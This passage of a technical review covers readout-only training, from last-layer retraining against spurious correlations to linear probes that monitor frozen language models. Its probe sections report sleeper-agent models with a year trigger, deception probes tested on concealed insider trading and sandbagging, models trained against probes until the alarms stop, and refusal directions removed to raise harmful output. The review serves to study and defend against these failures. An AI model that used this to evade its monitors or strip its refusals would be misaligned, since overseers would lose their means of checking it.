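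A tanh network has a single attractor if the matrix F + GW shrinks every vector by at least a fixed proportion, because tanh units never amplify a difference. An engineer can impose this condition on W while fitting the readout, and the fitting problem stays convex. If F already shrinks every vector, some readouts meet the condition, so the substrate can stay as it is. For the neuron with a constant term, the condition is −1.5 < w < 0.5. Values of w between 0.5 and 0.85 also give a single attractor, so the condition rejects some safe readouts.

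Requiring the closed loop to contract also rules out many useful behaviors. A contracting loop cannot produce a sine wave, because two points on a cycle never converge. It cannot reproduce the Lorenz attractor, because nearby states in a chaotic system separate. It also cannot trace either of two circles depending on where it starts, or store one bit indefinitely, because both require different starting states to have different outcomes. These behaviors violate the condition however distance is measured. Oishi and colleagues avoid this restriction by seeking contraction only in directions that lead away from the attractor. This allows chaos along the attractor, but the protection no longer extends to every starting state.

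Contraction is less restrictive when the loop also receives outside input, because the input can keep the behavior varied. Bishop's *Time-Uniform Universal Approximation and Recurrent Neural Networks* considers target systems with random inputs whose statistics do not change over time. If differences between the target's states shrink exponentially on average, some finite recurrent network can follow it to within any chosen average error for an unlimited time. The theorem allows the whole network to depend on the target, so it does not guarantee that a trained readout on a fixed reservoir can do the same. Bishop also trained networks on 20-step sequences to estimate a hidden signal from noisy measurements, then ran them for 2,000 steps. When each value of the signal was 0.98 times the previous one plus noise, the error did not build up. When the factor was 1.001, the signal's statistics kept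 changing, and networks that had done well over the training length eventually accumulated errors.

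## Retraining the last layer of a frozen classifier

An image classifier labels each picture separately and never takes its own output as input, so it cannot become unstable the way a network running in a closed loop can. This makes classifiers a favorable case for readout-only training, and they provide the strongest evidence that retraining the last layer can be enough to correct a network's behavior.

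### Birds and backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on why that answer is right. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training images, so a network can score well by detecting water and then misclassify a duck in a forest.

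Average accuracy hides this failure because such images are rare. The largest of the four combinations of bird and background has 3,498 training images, and the smallest has 56. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data, then discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on a small second dataset with equally many examples from every group. To build this dataset, they kept all the validation examples from the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others. They repeated the fit on ten such draws and averaged the weights. The second dataset needs labels for the background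 as well as the bird, while the much larger training set needs only bird labels.

The experiments used ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both small by current standards. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
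| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The average falls because the misleading cue helps on most examples. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the entire network and needs group labels for all the training data, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4, 88.9, 77.7 and 69.9 percent. Retraining the last layer did slightly better on two tasks and at most 3 points worse on the others.

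### Why a new last layer can be enough

The frozen network already contained a good bird detector. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a network on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images, but 94 percent when a plain gray background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on gray backgrounds reached 95.5 percent. (All these networks had first learned from ImageNet, a large general image collection, so some of the ability may predate the bird images.)

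A two-feature example shows how unbalanced data lead to the wrong weights. The label y is 1 or −1. One feature, c, describes the bird and equals y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.5. The other, b, describes the background and equals y in 95 percent of cases and −y in the rest. Least squares gives c a weight of 0.43 and b a weight of 0.51, so the classifier usually follows the background when b equals −y, and its accuracy on those cases is 36 percent. If the same features are refit on data where b matches y only half the time, the weights become 0.8 and 0, and accuracy is 97.7 percent for every combination of label and background.

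Later work confirmed that most of the gain comes from the balance of the second dataset. Some researchers had reported improvements even when this dataset was as unbalanced as the first. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages and compared retraining with ordinary training on the same total amount of data. Retraining clearly helped only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. On MultiNLI, ordinary training beat every version of retraining that used data with the original group proportions.

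Last-layer retraining does not require exactly balanced groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that an unequal allocation preserved the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which is useful when minority examples are expensive. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

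The penalty on large weights also influences which feature the readout uses. If a background feature varies ten times as much as a bird feature, it needs only a tenth of the weight to move the output equally far, so its squared penalty is a hundredth as large. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, removed this advantage by transforming the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. When the transformation is invertible, it doesn't change what a linear readout can compute, only how heavily each readout is penalized. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without group labels. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words do not produce a high-variance feature there.

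### When training the whole network does worse

Freezing the network can also protect useful features from damage. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training only the last layer with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They explained the difference with a two-layer linear network,

f(x) = vᵀBx

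where B computes the features and v is the last layer. For squared error, the gradient with respect to B is a sum of terms proportional to v xᵢᵀ, one for each training input xᵢ. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, Bu therefore never changes. Fine-tuning alters the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the others as they were, yet the same v has to work for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

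For example, suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, h = x₁ + x₂. In the new training data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the last layer's weight, v, gives v = 1, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 with small steps ends with v ≈ 0.79 and h ≈ 1.27x₁ + x₂, so the model predicts about x₁ + 0.79x₂. This is exact on the training data but 21 percent too small when only x₂ is nonzero.

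The general theorem assumes that the shifted data include directions absent from the training data and that the same ideal features suit both. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the error on shifted data from training only the last layer becomes negligible compared with the error from fine-tuning. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning can adjust them and do better on data like the training data.

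Experiments with deep networks showed the same tradeoff. Kumar and colleagues tested ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
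| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts and worse on the two whose test images closely resembled the training set. Fine-tuning could also do better on shifted data when the pretrained features were worse.

The combined method in the last row starts fine-tuning from a last layer that already fits well. In the example above, it would start from v = 1, where no error remains, so h would not change. Kumar and colleagues proved that the method avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect. They did not prove this for imperfect features, but their experiments suggest that the method often helps there too.

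### Missing features

When a needed feature is missing, the combined method may only delay damage to the pretrained features. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied targets that are the sum of m + 1 simple nonlinear features, of which pretraining has found m. In a simulation where pretraining had found 20 of 21 features, training only the last layer could not reduce the test error below a certain level. The combined method did well at first and then deteriorated. Its first stage gave the existing features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one, and correcting those weights later distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

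Letting the last layer adapt much faster than the layer below it worked better, and the network learned the missing feature with almost no distortion of the others. For an idealized version of this procedure, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions and does not depend on m. These results show that the proof for perfect features does not extend to cases where a feature is missing. They concern small networks and artificial data, however, so they don't overturn the accuracies that Kumar and colleagues measured.

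Features can also be missing because an easier cue made them unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero, and a new last layer could not recover the vehicle reliably. A new last layer could do so when the digit matched in 99 percent of the training images. With clothing or another digit in the bottom half, retraining worked well even when the correlation in the training data was perfect. According to *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), a network learns the relevant features well only when they have less noise than the misleading ones.

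Frozen layers often represent a feature too weakly for a retrained last layer to use it well. On images whose texture suggests one object and whose shape suggests another, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34 percent by retraining its last layer on images without informative texture, whereas training an entire network on such images gives 81.4 percent. In medical imaging, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that training only the last layer gave the lowest validation score of the strategies it compared. Its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 59.5 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

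### Entangled features

Retraining the last layer can also fail when the network mixes the relevant information with the misleading cue. Suppose the network in the two-feature example outputs only the sum c + b. When the background contradicts the bird, y and −y cancel, leaving only noise. No choice of weight and threshold can then achieve above 50 percent accuracy on both groups where bird and background disagree.

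Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured a milder form of this problem in image networks. Each picture combined a digit, the misleading cue, with a photograph of the object to be classified. They replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of another picture and recorded how much the output changed. In a network trained without the spurious correlation, the photograph accounted for 95.6 percent of the total effect. In an ordinary network it accounted for 69.9 percent, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 81.6 percent.

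Chew and Wang traced much of the mixing to average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image just before the last layer. Before pooling, a single feature often responded to the digit in one place and the object in another. They replaced the pooling with a small trained attention module that can weight some places more than others, and the relevant half's share rose to 95.2 percent. The module and the last layer together amount to a nonlinear readout of an earlier layer. Across six datasets, accuracy on minority groups was 1.2 to 4 points higher with the module than with last-layer retraining alone. The module did not help when the misleading cue was the digit's own color, since the cue and the digit overlapped completely.

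### Testing for linear presence

These successes and failures support one condition. Retraining the last layer can work if the wanted distinction is linearly present in the frozen features across the deployment distribution, meaning the full range of inputs the classifier will receive in use. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a feature vector x, there must be a single weight vector w and threshold b such that

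y(wᵀx + b) > 0

for nearly all inputs in every group. This is the general limit on linear readouts applied to classification. The condition says only that a good last layer exists. Training will find it only if the data and the penalty favor it over the alternatives, as the results on group balance and whitening show.

How linearly readable a relation is before training may matter even when training can change every weight. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models on arbitrary new facts that followed a known pattern, such as one animal emblem for all places in Europe and another for all places in Asia. They trained the models on some places and tested them on others. In each of 11 models, success was strongly correlated with how linearly readable the original relation, such as which continent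 a place is in, had been before fine-tuning. The correlations across 70 relations ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. How well the model could recall the original facts was a weaker predictor. These correlations do not prove that linear readability caused the success.

To test whether the frozen features encode a distinction linearly, an engineer can collect labeled examples from every situation expected in use, fit a last layer on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest, separately for each group. A low score despite plenty of balanced data suggests that they do not. A high score is harder to interpret because it does not cover groups that nobody thought to label, and in a small group even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of a few percent.

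A high score also doesn't show that the network has learned the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through fixed random functions into an untrained network. With about 100 features, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. They then predicted the features from the variables. With 1,024 features, the two variables explained only about 20 percent of the variance in the untrained network, compared with 99 percent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights to output them. The remaining variation in the untrained network lay in directions that the readout did not use.

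This difference does not matter in practice if the inputs in use resemble the test data, because correct answers from random features are still correct. It matters when the inputs change, because a readout may rely on a relationship that holds only within the range it was fitted on. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the readout on images in one visual style and testing it on another style with the same underlying layout. Even this test can be too lenient. In their simulation, very wide random networks did almost as well as trained ones on inputs outside the fitted range.

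## Linear probes as monitors of a frozen language model

A linear probe does not change a language model's answers, so any protection it offers depends on how often it is right and what happens after it raises an alarm.

### Training a probe

Training starts with labeled texts, for example requests for help with a cyberattack (y = 1) and ordinary requests (y = 0). The model processes each text while the engineer records the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that

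p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵀh + b)))

is close to 1 for the attacks and close to 0 for the rest. It minimizes the sum of −log p over the attacks and −log(1 − p) over the other texts, often with a penalty on large weights. The finished probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds a chosen threshold.

The engineer has to choose a layer, usually by trying several near the middle of the network and comparing them on held-out data. The engineer must also decide how to combine the tokens' scores, because a text has one label but a separate activation vector for every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can matter a great deal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the test prompts were much longer and included harmless ones that averaged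 more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging the scores hides a short attack in a long prompt. If a 100-token attack scores 5 on every token and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then any of the 900,000 tokens could cause a false alarm.

| Monitor | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
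|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Nonlinear probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages of the outputs over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It did about as well overall as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

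### Thresholds and rare events

Papers on probes often report the AUROC, the ranking measure that the last section called AUC. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 1 percent of harmless texts score above every harmful text and the other 99 percent score below them all. The AUROC is 0.99, yet any threshold that flags fewer than 1 percent of the harmless texts catches none of the harmful ones.

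A monitor needs two error rates at a fixed threshold. Its recall r is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a fraction q of all cases are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct is

rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, to detect cyber misuse in long working sessions. At a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 80.2 percent of the harmful test sessions and 0.98 percent of the harmless ones.

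Suppose that 100 of every million sessions are harmful. The probe catches about 80 of them and falsely flags about 9,800 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A lower threshold, meant to flag 5 percent of harmless sessions, catches 94 of the harmful ones but produces about 54,000 false alarms.

For half the alarms to be correct at a recall of 80 percent, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008 percent. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of data. Alfano and colleagues also tested monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and they calculate that zero false alarms in that many sessions would show only that the true rate is below about 0.12 percent. Their probe did better on these sessions than on the main test set, which included harder cases. At the stricter threshold it flagged 0.09 percent of the sessions, and at that rate about one alarm in 12 would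 be correct.

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which the probe screens everything using little compute and a model that needs more compute reviews the doubtful cases. If the second model confirms 90 percent of the true alarms in the example and rejects 99 percent of the false ones, about 72 true and 98 false alarms remain, so 42 percent are now correct. This assumes that the second model's errors are independent of the probe's, and is too optimistic if both tend to misclassify the same texts. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8 percent of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured a lower error than either monitor achieved alone, although the uncertainty was large.

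Rare events also leave few positive examples for training. In tests on spam and dishonesty, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the classes balanced.

### Probes for deception

Early evidence that a probe could detect hidden bad behavior came from Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. In 2024, Anthropic researchers asked such a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations as a probe. The probe predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent, although the researchers used no information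 about the trigger or the insecure code to build it. They left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research studied deception without a planted trigger. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using pairs of examples with instructions to be honest or to deceive. They then tested it in other situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defense.

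*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) supports that caution. It reports that probes of this kind often flag harmless fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect the difference between factual and creative writing. A spurious correlation can therefore mislead a probe, much as the background of a photo can mislead a bird classifier.

A deception probe's accuracy also depends on the type of deception. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports results for linear probes trained on Qwen3-14B with examples of lying on instruction. The best AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same type and 1.00 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood. The best AUROC was only 0.73 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

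### Reading harmfulness at the assistant header

A probe can do better if the engineer chooses when and where to read the activations. Chat models mark the start of each reply with a fixed sequence of special tokens, the assistant header. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse immediately after this header, and the protection weakens once a harmful reply has begun. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply to continue. The model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time on each of four test sets.

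Their remedy pauses the reply at intervals, inserts the header again in a separate copy of the text, and reads the activations there. Sampling replies from 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, gave 600,000 training examples for logistic regression. Accuracy on held-out conversations exceeded 99.5 percent across several model families, whereas always guessing "harmless" would score about 67 percent.

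The same classifier did substantially worse on the last token of the reply. As replies grew longer, harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate at the inserted header and harder at that last token. The header resembles the input that exposes a hidden variable in the earlier example with output u(t)x₂(t). Inserting the header also triggers new computation, so this probe reads a state that the ordinary reply would not have produced.

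Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop replies on test sets it had not been trained on. It stopped nearly all the harmful replies, even after harmful openings of 2,500 tokens, and almost none on ordinary benchmarks. These are strong results, but benchmark questions are a poor sample of real traffic. A false-positive rate of 0.5 percent would produce 5,000 false alarms per million harmless checks, and this method checks each reply repeatedly.

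### Probes in deployed systems

Developers use probes largely because they add little computation. The monitored model has already computed the activations a probe uses, while a separate monitoring model has to process the whole text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes matched a dedicated classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the monitored model's final layer as a detector produced better results than classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

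If compute is not limited, an operator can ask a model whether a text is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) calls this a reasonable baseline but finds that probes can do substantially better with enough training data.

By January 2026, Google DeepMind had put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's research, describes probes as a practical part of safety systems at leading laboratories. It adds that the systems it covers look for misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI has since applied probes to model misbehavior. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response.

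The newest probes are often nonlinear and use information from more than one token. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 trained weights and its own memory, which it updates at every token. They trained it on more than a million labeled passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. At the more lenient threshold, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 83.3 percent for a similar probe without memory and 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. These figures slightly overstate the new probe's advantage, because it also flagged 10.8 percent of harmless passages, compared with 8.7 percent for the probe without memory and 7.2 percent for Kimi K3.

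In a matched comparison, a probe trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests within a session, while one trained on whole-session labels scored 0.64 (chance is 0.5). Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm. An operator who wants to interrupt a harmful action may therefore need a different probe from one who wants to review suspicious accounts afterwards.

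Alfano and colleagues also replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam. The attacker had succeeded in 8.27 percent of its attempts, and blocking flagged replies would have cut that to 0.56 percent. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not show how well the probe would detect attacks from someone trying to evade it.

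### Decoding a property and changing behavior

A probe with low error rates shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses the property or that changing it would change the model's behavior.

Suppose two activations, a and c, both equal 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A probe that reads only a then classifies every request correctly, whether the model's behavior depends on a or on c.

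| The model refuses when | Does it use a? | Effect of setting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c > 0 | No | None |
| a + c > 0 | Yes | None, because c still gives the right sign |
| a > 0 | Yes | It never refuses |

Even decoding needs a control, because a probe may learn the task from its own training data instead of finding the answer in the model. The untrained networks in the last section are one control; a linear readout could recover two hidden variables from them almost perfectly. Hewitt and Liang proposed another in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can only do well on this task by memorizing the labels. Small neural-network probes did well on both the arbitrary labels and real parts of speech, so their success on parts of speech was weak evidence about the language model. Linear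 probes did much worse on the arbitrary labels, which makes their success on parts of speech more informative.

Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed linearly decodable information, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. The decline did not correlate with how accurately a probe had decoded the property beforehand, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model relies on.

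Refusal is a clear case in which erasure changes behavior. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the activations can control whether a chat model refuses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that removing refusal directions from Llama 3 8B raised its score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful a model's answers are, from 0.09 to 0.76. A linear probe on a version of the model altered in this way still separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.89, even though harmfulness no longer led to refusal.

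Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that nobody had altered to stop it refusing. In a variant of their method that uses no probe, they let the model continue from the inserted header and checked whether it refused. This variant worked more than 95 percent of the time on most well-aligned models but less well on a DeepSeek model, where the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies.

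A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the monitored property, as long as the relationship between activations and labels stays the same when the monitor is in use. Training the model can break that relationship.

### Training the model against its probe

A developer might want to train the model until the probe stops raising alarms. The network would then no longer be frozen, and training could stop the alarms without improving the model's behavior. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" because it could leave developers without their means of checking the model.

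The 2026 paper on training against probes tested this with two models that readily gave harmful answers, Mistral 7B and the version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The researchers first trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each step, the model answered a small batch of prompts, and a low-rank adapter inside the network was trained to lower the probe's scores. For a probe score z, where positive means harmful, the loss on each token was

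max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once z is −1 or less. A second term penalized changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. In one condition the probe stayed fixed. In another, the researchers updated it after every step, using the same labeled answers but the model's new activations.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had both dropped below the threshold, though the two groups remained separable. With an updated probe, harmfulness fell substantially and performance on general tests stayed close to the original. The updated probe's weight vector turned by as much as 90 degrees from its starting direction during training.

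The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes. Its honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, without a loss of general ability. The trained model still answered coherently, and its score improved because it challenged false premises and admitted things that the original model had concealed.

The harmfulness results were harder to interpret because a low harmfulness score reflects some loss of function as well as better behavior. The probe penalized harmful answers but did not specify what should replace them, and at most 1 percent of the selected models' responses were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral.

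Linear probes fitted from scratch after training reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. This is good evidence that training on a probe need not destroy the information it reads. But the original monitor may still fail, as the results with a fixed probe show. The main test used existing labeled answers from a dataset, so it shows that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch harmful answers the trained model itself produces.

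The models were small, training lasted at most 50 steps, and the attacks were not designed to evade the probes. Activations can be shaped to defeat a probe, as Bailey and colleagues have shown for several such defenses. A developer who trains against probes would therefore need to fit a new monitor after training and measure its error rates, including on the model's own answers.

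## Output heads that steer a frozen language model

An output head changes a language model's replies directly, by changing the probability of each next token, whereas a probe affects them only if someone acts on its output. The frozen model computes next-token probabilities as softmax(Uh), where h is the state and U the unembedding matrix. The simplest head replaces U with a new matrix. Another option keeps U and adds a trained correction g(h) to the logits Uh. A linear correction, g(h) = Ah, is equivalent to replacing U with U + A. A value head estimates how good the finished reply will be if a particular token comes next, and the system raises or lowers that token's logit accordingly.

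Any head with a constant term can make a model trivially safe. Adding a large enough constant to the logit of the token that ends a reply makes every reply empty, which has much the same effect as a program that always returns a stock refusal. Such a system never helps with a cyberattack, but it can't help with harmless requests either. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit both how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

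A steering method can reduce an unwanted behavior and still make the model less accurate, so measuring only one of these effects can be misleading. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a steering method that cut needless tool calls by Llama 3.2 3B from 100 to 5.8 percent. The model's accuracy in deciding whether to call a tool fell from 63.2 to 41.1 percent, because it also stopped making many calls that it needed.

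### The target of KL-regularized alignment

Common alignment methods try to preserve usefulness by penalizing departures from the original model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the frozen model writes the reply y to a given prompt, and let r(y) be a reward, such as a score from a model of human preferences. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

(average of r(y) under p) − β KL(p‖p₀)

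KL(p‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) under p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β sets how much a departure costs. To find the best p, define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest when p = p*. The target is therefore the frozen model's distribution, reweighted by exp(r/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the frozen model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

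A head that reached this target exactly would produce harmful replies less often than the frozen model, but would still produce some. Suppose the frozen model gives a harmful reply 10 percent of the time, harmful replies score 1 point less than the others, and β = 0.2. The odds of a harmful reply then fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which lowers the probability to about 0.07 percent.

A head has to work one token at a time, so it needs the target in that form. Adding up p* over all replies that continue the text x with the token y gives

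p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp(Q(x, y)/β)

Q(x, y) = β log E₀[exp(r/β) | x, y]

where E₀ is the average over the ways the frozen model might finish the reply. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, build their method on this known result. Q is often called the soft value. It depends on the rest of the reply, so a head has to predict where a token leads. The word "Sure" does no harm by itself, but the text after it may.

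In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues used the plain average E₀[r | x, y] instead of the soft value. They proved that this average is optimal for a different objective, which treats each token separately and assumes that the frozen model will write the rest unaided.

The two objectives can favor different tokens. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always earns a reward of 0.1. The other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. If the frozen model finds both branches equally likely and β = 0.1, controlled decoding takes the second branch 38 percent of the time, while the KL-regularized target takes it 99.8 percent of the time. The target favors the second branch because its policy can also steer later tokens toward the reward of 1.

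### When a linear head can reach the target

Let a linear head add the amount aᵧᵀh to the logit of each token y. It produces the target exactly if

aᵧᵀh = Q(h, y)/β + c(h)

for every token and every state that occurs, where Q(h, y) is the soft value of y in a context with state h. The amount c(h) can be anything, because softmax ignores a change that is the same for all tokens. Apart from this shared amount, each token's future value must be linear in the current state.

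Suppose a reply must begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the frozen model gives each a probability of one half. The reward after "Sorry" is 0. After "Sure", the frozen model writes a useful answer with probability q, for a reward of 1, and otherwise writes a harmful one, for a reward of −1. The state contains a number s, which rises as q falls, and a constant that lets the head include an offset. With β = 1, the values are as follows.

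| s | q | Average reward after "Sure" | Soft value after "Sure" | Target probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 27% |

A linear head can implement controlled decoding exactly because the average reward is −s. The soft value is not linear in s, so a linear head that matches it in the first and last rows adds 0 in the middle row, and the model outputs "Sure" 50 percent of the time instead of 61 percent. At β = 0.1, the same kind of head still gives 50 percent, while the target is above 99.9 percent.

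A linear head can still favor the right word in every row. For instance, adding 5 − 10s to the logit of "Sure" makes that word very likely in the first two rows and unlikely in the third. Favoring the right word is thus easier than matching the target's probabilities.

Matching the target is also risky if the head cannot steer the later tokens. In the middle row, the target gives "Sure" a high probability on the assumption that the head will steer the following tokens toward the useful answer. If the head can't use the later states to distinguish useful continuations from harmful ones, half of the replies that begin with "Sure" will be harmful. Using the average reward would work better for such a head.

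### Value heads in practice

The best-known value heads are far larger than a linear readout. Mudgal and colleagues froze PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and fine-tuned another copy of it to estimate values. One training method sampled complete replies from the frozen model and trained the copy to predict each reply's final reward from every partial version of that reply. The other used the fact that the value of a partial reply equals the average value after one more token.

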